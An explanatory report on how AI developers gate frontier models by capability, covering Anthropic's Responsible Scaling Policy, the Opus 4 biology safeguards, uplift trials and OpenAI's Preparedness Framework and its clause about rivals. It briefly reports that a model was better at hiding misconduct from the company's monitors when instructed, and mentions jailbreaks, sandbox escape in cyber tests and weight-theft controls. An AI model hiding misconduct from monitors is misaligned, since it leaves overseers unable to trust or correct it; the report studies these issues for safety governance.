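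### One ability ahead of trend

Cybersecurity is a recent example of uneven progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately, using the public evidence available in June.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 tests into a cybersecurity version of its index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models could rarely do.

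The evidence was less clear for finding flaws. Software companies and other organisations using Mythos Preview reported 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too.

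An attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, so a jump in one ability can greatly increase the danger. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw 80 per cent of the time but can exploit it only 10 per cent of the time, so 8 per cent of attacks succeed. If the exploit rate rises to 70 per cent, 56 per cent of attacks succeed, even though the model is no better at finding flaws. The average of the two rates would rise proportionally much less, from 45 to 75 per cent.

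Small numbers of attempts can exaggerate a jump in ability. In one simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time, so some of the other models may not have been as far behind as they looked.

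In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought that the model fit the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that its cyber abilities had crossed a threshold and become "quite scary". Both can be true, because abilities that improve steadily will still cross a fixed threshold at some point.

### Getting more from the same model

A test measures what a model can do with particular instructions, tools and computing power, all of which people can improve later without retraining the model. Wei and colleagues describe an early example, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It improved large models' results on mathematical word problems but didn't help small ones. A developer who tried it only on a small model could easily have underestimated what it would do for a larger one.

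Tools that check a model's work can make it much more likely to complete a task, without any change to its weights. In the ten-step task described earlier, the model has an 80 per cent chance of success on each step. If a tool detects every failed step and the model can try it once more, the chance for each step rises to 96 per cent, and the chance of completing the task rises from 11 to 66 per cent. Real tools miss some errors, and models often repeat their mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

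More computing power lets a model think longer or make more attempts. Sixteen independent attempts at the original task, without the checking tool, would raise the chance of at least one success from 11 to 84 per cent. OpenAI allows for this in its simulated network attacks by reporting whether any of 16 attempts succeeds. Stronger models also seem to make better use of long runs. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-4o stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, whereas Epoch relied on runs of 100 million tokens for later models.

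Testers try to anticipate these gains. METR first tries different tools and settings on a small set of tasks, then runs the full evaluation with the best combination and checks that the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. But testers can't try techniques that don't exist yet, and anyone who later invents one can apply it to a model whose weights are public.

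Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Some of the first published results for Mythos Preview came from an early version whose cyber abilities were close to those of GPT-5.5. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations a much stronger version, which people who relied on the early results underestimated.

### How much warning a gate needs

A buffer below the threshold gives enough warning only if people can measure the curve accurately and it rises slowly enough. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 80 hours and its best model is at 40 hours. At the current rate, the next doubling will take about 3.6 months, and testing will take some of that time.

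Measurement error can be larger than this margin. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is five and a half times the estimate, a gap equal to nearly nine months of progress at the current rate. To be safe, a developer would have had to start work on safeguards while its best estimate was still far below the threshold.

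Forecasts have not been reliable enough to make up for this. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too low. By November leading models had reached about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

The speed of progress can also serve as a threshold. Anthropic's policy includes one that applies when AI abilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most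 informative before the assessment was made public. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). When progress is twice as fast, a buffer meant to give a year's warning gives only six months.

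## Anthropic's safety levels and their first use, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy that gates models by capability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and covered only catastrophes. Anthropic (2023) defined these as devastation, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that could not have happened without it.

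### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the numbered biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, where each higher level requires stricter precautions. The first version of the policy defined three ASLs.

| Level | What the model can do | Protection against theft | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
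| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous ability, but too unreliably to be useful | Enough to stop opportunistic attackers | Refusal training, usage rules, misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Enough to make theft unlikely by criminals or terrorists, and expensive for states | The ASL-2 measures, plus stronger detection and long attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, which must fail |

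Unlike the germs covered by the highest biosafety level, ASL-4 models did not yet exist. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic had to have protection against theft in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and protection against misuse in place before anyone, including staff, used it. Protection against theft had to come first because a thief could remove a model's refusals. For the same reason, Anthropic judged a model's level by its underlying abilities, ignoring any training to refuse.

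If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until they caught up, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It withdrew this promise in February 2026.

A revision in October 2024 separated the thresholds from the levels, so that "ASL-3" now referred only to a set of safeguards. By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that crossed it needed both sets of ASL-3 safeguards. The higher one concerned help to state weapons programmes. The other two thresholds concerned AI research. A model would cross one if it could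 fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the other if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but promised to keep studying them.

### Why the buffer was wider than the gap between tests

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a company doubles its computation and finds a method that gets twice as much from each unit, effective compute rises fourfold.

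Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should fail the safety test at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. The buffer had to be more than fourfold because a model's effective compute could grow fourfold between a test it narrowly passed and the next one.

Suppose the danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, and a model has just passed a test while barely below the warning point.

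| Buffer | Warning point | Model at the last test it passed | Model at the next test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 | 19.9 | 79.6 | Already past the danger point |
| 4 times | 15 | 14.9 | 59.6 | Caught, with almost no room left |
| 6 times | 10 | 9.9 | 39.6 | Caught, with room to grow by half |

Testing takes time, and Anthropic wanted to be able to continue training while it tested. Dividing the sixfold buffer by the fourfold gap leaves room for effective compute to grow by a factor of 1.5 during testing. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, growth by a factor of 1.5 takes about six weeks.

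When a test gave a warning, Anthropic's next step depended on whether the safeguards were ready.

1. If protection against theft was ready for the next level, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training.
2. If not, it would pause training and check whether the warning was a false alarm. After a false alarm, it had to write better tests and update the policy before resuming.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its protection against theft in place.
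4. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

The sixfold buffer was the weak point, because to build it testers had to know how a current test score relates to what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and running others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

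The revised policy dropped the sixfold figure because the science of testing was not mature enough to support it. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, since the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic was probably right that the sixfold figure was falsely precise, but without a stated buffer, outsiders could no longer check whether a fourfold gap was safe.

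In its place, Anthropic required staff to make the case that a model was still well short of each threshold once it was notably more capable than the last one fully tested. They had to map the likely ways of misusing the model, test it with its refusals removed, try the techniques a realistic attacker would use and forecast how much further it might improve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then judged the case. If the case failed, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, even without evidence that it had.

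### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used this rule for the first time in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The concern was biological weapons. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the launch the policy's first real test. Anthropic published most of its test results, along with the cut-offs it had chosen.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4's result |
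|---|---|---|
| People planning how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the score without it is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for the model alone | Below 0.50 rules out concern; above 0.80 confirms it | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1 per cent | Above it |
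| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80 per cent | Beat them on 17 questions, or 52 per cent |
| Designing DNA that gets past manufacturers' safety screening | A workable design that also evades screening | Managed each part separately, never both together |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

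The planning trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, although every plan contained at least one critical failure.

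The ratio of 2.53 was within Anthropic's limit, but the groups were too small to give a very precise estimate. If the internet group had averaged 22 per cent, which is well within the reported margin of 13 points, the ratio would have been 2.86 and Opus 4 would have been over the limit. No model could have reached the upper cut-off, a ratio of five, in this trial, because even a perfect score would have been only four times the internet group's average.

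Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4. The tests did distinguish Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic assessed alongside it. Sonnet 4's ratio was 1.70, and Anthropic judged that it did not need ASL-3. But Sonnet 4 had also scored between the two cut-offs on both virology tasks, so Anthropic had to make an overall judgement from mixed results in this case too.

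The test results were only one reason for the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted practice in running them, and could still remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

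### What Anthropic switched on, and what it cost

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, because someone building a weapon would need help over many conversations, not just a single fact. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report such jailbreaks, ran slower checks on past conversations, and let some vetted organisations work with fewer restrictions.

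Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect model weights from theft. An employee who needed access to the weights had to get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. A more unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits a second, copying them out would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic's limits were still preliminary, and it hoped to tighten them until undetected theft would be very difficult.

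Anthropic had changed the standard earlier that month. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been sensible, but it shows how easily a company can change a requirement when it writes the standard and also decides whether it has met it.

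Anthropic described the extra computing the classifiers needed as "moderate" and expected them to block some legitimate questions by mistake. Security work occupied 5.2 per cent of its employees, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it had thought necessary. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It had been preparing the safeguards since 2023 and had them running at launch, so the launch did not test whether it would withhold a finished model.

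### The zone of ambiguity

In the same retrospective, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average on the image-based virology test, and Anthropic had still judged it safe to release under ASL-2. A test can no longer distinguish between new models once they all pass it. Within weeks of the Opus 4 launch, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these measure the danger of amateurs making weapons.

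Much of the doubt is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. If novices fail in the laboratory because they lack it, even excellent written advice from a model may not help them much. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran in 2024. The trial found no sign that Claude helped, but both groups did surprisingly well. This suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. The trial had eight participants and fairly basic tasks, so it could not show much either way.

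A much larger trial ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone, without instructions or a list of materials, on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

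The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as those without AI to 2.6 times as likely.

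The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

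The trial is good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the models' full potential, because the results also depended on how well beginners used them. METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the trial, notes that 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a model might have spotted what was going wrong. The trial also did not cover experts, who may need help with different things.

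It also came too late to inform the decision about Opus 4. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any launch, and using them to help interpret the results of quick tests. This would work only for models whose developers can tighten the safeguards later, which excludes those with published weights.

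### Capability and risk

Like other capability thresholds, Anthropic's do not specify how likely an attack is. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that developers should define their levels by absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI.

Risk can rise by much less than ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold gain for novices, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Whether a doubling is tolerable depends on the baseline risk, even if the model's ability is the same. If the yearly chance of such an outbreak were 0.02 per cent, doubling it would add 0.02 percentage points, twice the suggested limit. If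 the chance were 0.004 per cent, doubling it would add less than half the limit.

The best reply to the criticism comes from the same example. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an outbreak to within a factor of five, so a company under pressure to launch could choose a convenient estimate, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

Anthropic's levels also never depended on capability alone. The 2023 version compared the risk from a model with the risk from search engines and textbooks, and let a model drop to a lower level if defences improved. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each dangerous release would make the next look acceptable. The cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 in the planning trial also came from Anthropic's analysis of how much added risk was tolerable. The critics are right that somebody has to judge how much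 risk is tolerable. A capability threshold lets a company make that judgement once, in advance, but can also make it harder to see, because the threshold is expressed as a test score.

### Acting on doubt and persuading others

The Opus 4 decision can be read as the gate working as designed. Anthropic could not show that the model was safe under its old safeguards, so it added stronger ones without waiting for proof of danger. Proof would have required a trial lasting months, and the trial that Hong and colleagues ran did not provide it. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Acting early was fairly safe here because Anthropic could adjust the classifiers or turn them off. METR's post also supports acting early, since good classifiers take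 months to build and a company that waits for a clear result will not have them when it needs them.

Anthropic also hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In 2026 it conceded that this had mostly failed, because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is a good enough reason for a company to restrict its own product, but a competitor can answer that its own tests show nothing alarming, or that it has not run any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed only Anthropic as having run a trial with human participants.

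Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later introduced comparable classifiers for biological weapons. This suggests that safeguards can spread between companies without proof of danger, at least while they are affordable.

Both readings are therefore partly right, and the cost of the safeguards largely decides which applies. A company can accept applying ASL-3 unnecessarily if this only requires some extra computing and frustrates a few biologists. The next level was supposed to protect the weights from states, which is far more expensive. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold that would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. More expensive safeguards make it more tempting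 to interpret an ambiguous result as showing that the model is below the threshold.

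## OpenAI's thresholds and its clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first set of capability levels in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and revised it heavily in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI meets four conditions.

### Two thresholds in three areas

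The framework covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks abilities in three areas, chosen because the abilities could plausibly cause such harm and tests can measure them. The harm must also be beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

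| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
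| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must protect a High model from theft during development and may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had.

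The framework's requirements for a model that reaches High differ by area. For self-improvement, it requires only stronger security. For cybersecurity, before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, it must also guard against the model acting harmfully on its own, because a model that can break into computers might disable the systems that monitor it.

One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether progress is five times as fast as in 2024, which would give a very late warning. If OpenAI needed three months to confirm that speed, its models would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, but that is harder to measure.

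The 2023 version also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI dropped them because they "were not operationally involved", meaning that it did nothing differently when a model moved from one to the other. But they had given outsiders a simple public warning that a model was getting closer to High. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) points out that recent models had already reached Medium in that category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it could address it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

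### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model covered by the framework. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards.

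The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms that it can renew. A committee of OpenAI's board can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI can ask outside experts for their opinions, but they have no vote.

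This gives the people who want to launch a model a lot of influence over those who assess it. The assessors also apply a loose standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI lists many possible safeguards and ways to test them, but describes them as illustrations and sets no minimum test results.

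OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model already on sale, had refused 59 per cent of a set of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks. Its successor, Astra, refused 91.5 per cent. These figures do not show that Sol was unsafe, because other safeguards, such as filters, can stop some of the requests that a model fails to refuse. But the framework provides no way to work out whether either refusal rate is high enough.

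### From the first High model to the first Critical one

When OpenAI revised the framework, it still considered its models too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards. That changed within three months.

| Model | Date | Level and area |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | August 2025 | High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity |
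| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated versions | August 2026 | High in both |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity |

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had made much the same decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

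OpenAI soon began releasing High models for everyday use. It treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for everyday chat, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In August 2026 it replaced that model with updated versions of GPT-5.6, including a new default for free ChatGPT users, and rated those High in both areas too. The High threshold now determines which safeguards a model has, rather than whether the general public can use it, so any weakening of those safeguards could affect a very large number of users.

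Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI tested it on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. The threshold requires such success against "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether these examples were enough, and it decided they were.

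OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its safeguards before releasing Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better behaved than Sol but also better at hiding misconduct from the company's monitors when testers told it to. The chief executive therefore has some difficult judgements to make when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Two weeks before Astra's release, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as future work. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

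### The clause about rivals

If another leading developer releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, the clause allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. Any adjustment is subject to four conditions.

1. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
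3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). Still, there is a reasonable case for it. If a rival published the weights of a model that could plan cyberattacks, determined attackers would use that model. OpenAI's restrictions would then offer less protection while still hindering people who repair software. A company that cannot change its rules openly may also be tempted to ignore them quietly. Anthropic's policy has also included provisions about competitors.

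OpenAI's clause changes the safeguards but not the thresholds. The High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, regardless of what rivals have released since. A model that would have been High in 2025 is therefore still High even if every competitor sells something similar.

There is no clear sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It would have to acknowledge doing so publicly, and its announcements about Astra do not. They describe stricter safeguards, including for work inside the company. The clause's wording also appears unchanged since OpenAI wrote it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law, has no equivalent clause but leaves the older document containing the clause in force.

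### How three developers could raise the risk without breaking a promise

Suppose three developers sell models that could help with cyberattacks. Each has promised that if it loosens its safeguards, it will remain slightly safer than its most careless rival. Each considers only marginal risk, which is the risk its own decision would add to what already exists.

The table gives the percentage chance that an attacker gets dangerous help from each company's model. The last column assumes attackers know which model is weakest and always choose it.

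| What happens | A | B | C | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three start with strong safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C releases a model with a flaw it did not know about | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A loosens its safeguards but stays safer than C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B does the same | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| C repairs its model until it is safer than A's and B's | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| A releases a model with an unknown flaw | 20 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
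| B and C loosen theirs but stay safer than A | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| A repairs its model until it is safer than B's and C's | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

An attacker's chance of success rises from 1 to 18 per cent in two steps, both caused by accidents, although no company breaks its promise. A and B add no risk at first when they loosen their safeguards after C's mistake, because attackers already prefer C's model. But once C repairs its model, attackers can turn to A and B, so the risk falls only to 9 per cent. It would have returned to 1 per cent if every company had kept or restored its original safeguards.

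The risk ratchets up because each accident raises it and the companies' reactions stop it from falling all the way back. A wrongly assumes that C's weakness is permanent. C can then use A's and B's weaker safeguards to justify repairing only part of the damage.

The marginal argument is even weaker if attackers try more than one model. Suppose an attacker tries all three, and success with one is independent of success with the others. After C's accident, the chance that at least one attempt works is about 12 per cent. When A loosens its safeguards, that chance immediately rises to 19 per cent, even though A's model is still safer than C's.

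### What the conditions would prevent

The requirement to confirm a rival's failure would prevent some of this. OpenAI could not loosen its safeguards because of a rumour, and a rival might well fix an accidental flaw while OpenAI was still checking. But a rival cannot recall published weights, and that is also the case where OpenAI would have the best argument for adjusting.

The condition about overall risk could be the most powerful, but its effect depends on what OpenAI compares. In the example, A meets the condition if it compares the risk just before and just after its decision, since the figure stays at 10 per cent, but not if it considers what would happen once C repaired its model. The framework doesn't specify which comparison to make, over what period, or how large an increase is "meaningful", and OpenAI carries out the assessment itself.

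Public acknowledgement would let staff, customers and governments object, and a company might decide that the embarrassment was not worth the extra sales. Every other developer would also learn that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards, and a rival with a similar clause could use that as a reason to weaken its own.

OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so it can't simply copy the rival's safeguards, but this limit falls whenever the rival's standards fall. Each company in the table meets this requirement every time it loosens its own safeguards. The framework has no fixed minimum and no duty to restore the old safeguards once the rival has repaired its model, either of which would limit the damage.

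OpenAI can also consider rivals without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this affects the decision. The four conditions therefore restrict OpenAI more when it officially changes the required safeguards than when it makes an ordinary judgement that a particular model's safeguards are sufficient.

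### Shorter tests and a missing report

Competition may affect how carefully a company tests its models even before the company changes any written rule. In April 2025, days before OpenAI published the revised framework, the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, down from months. It also reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and that one of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

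The newspaper did not name the people who gave these accounts, and OpenAI has not published schedules that would confirm or disprove them. The company responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and The Decoder quotes it as saying it had found "a good balance".

The framework does document a move towards faster tests. OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needed tests that could keep up. It made automated tests compulsory for every covered model and left the slower studies to the Safety Advisory Group's discretion. This fits the newspaper's account but doesn't show how many days anyone had to test. Automated tests can be as good as slower ones for some purposes, but METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure how long a task a model can complete, and laboratory trials with novices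 take months.

The evidence about GPT-4.1 is firmer. OpenAI released the model on 14 April 2025, the day before it published the revised framework. The release came without a system card, the report on safety tests that had accompanied OpenAI's other major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card.

That answer is consistent with the framework, which applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers lesser updates whose abilities have grown unexpectedly, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 probably added little danger. The weakness is that OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, and outsiders have less information to check that decision when it publishes no report.

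### Comparing promises across companies

OpenAI's framework is more specific than some of its competitors' policies. It includes capability thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development, whereas three of the twelve policies METR compared have no capability thresholds. Without thresholds, a company has wide freedom to decide when a model has become dangerous.

A policy can have the right headings and still be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Few companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate.

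These differences make it hard for OpenAI to prove that its safeguards are more protective than a rival's. Anterola and colleagues found that companies often define their thresholds in ways that outsiders cannot compare. The rival may also not publish its test results. Even if both companies report how often their models refuse dangerous requests, they may have used different requests. Running the same attacks against both models would give a fairer comparison. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which could make part of that comparison possible.

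## A model of two developers deciding whether to wait

Whether competition leads developers to bypass a gate depends on what each expects to gain by waiting and what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, gives an exact answer in a simple case. Suppose two developers have each trained a model that has reached a gate. Each can hold its model back until the safeguards are ready or deploy it without them.

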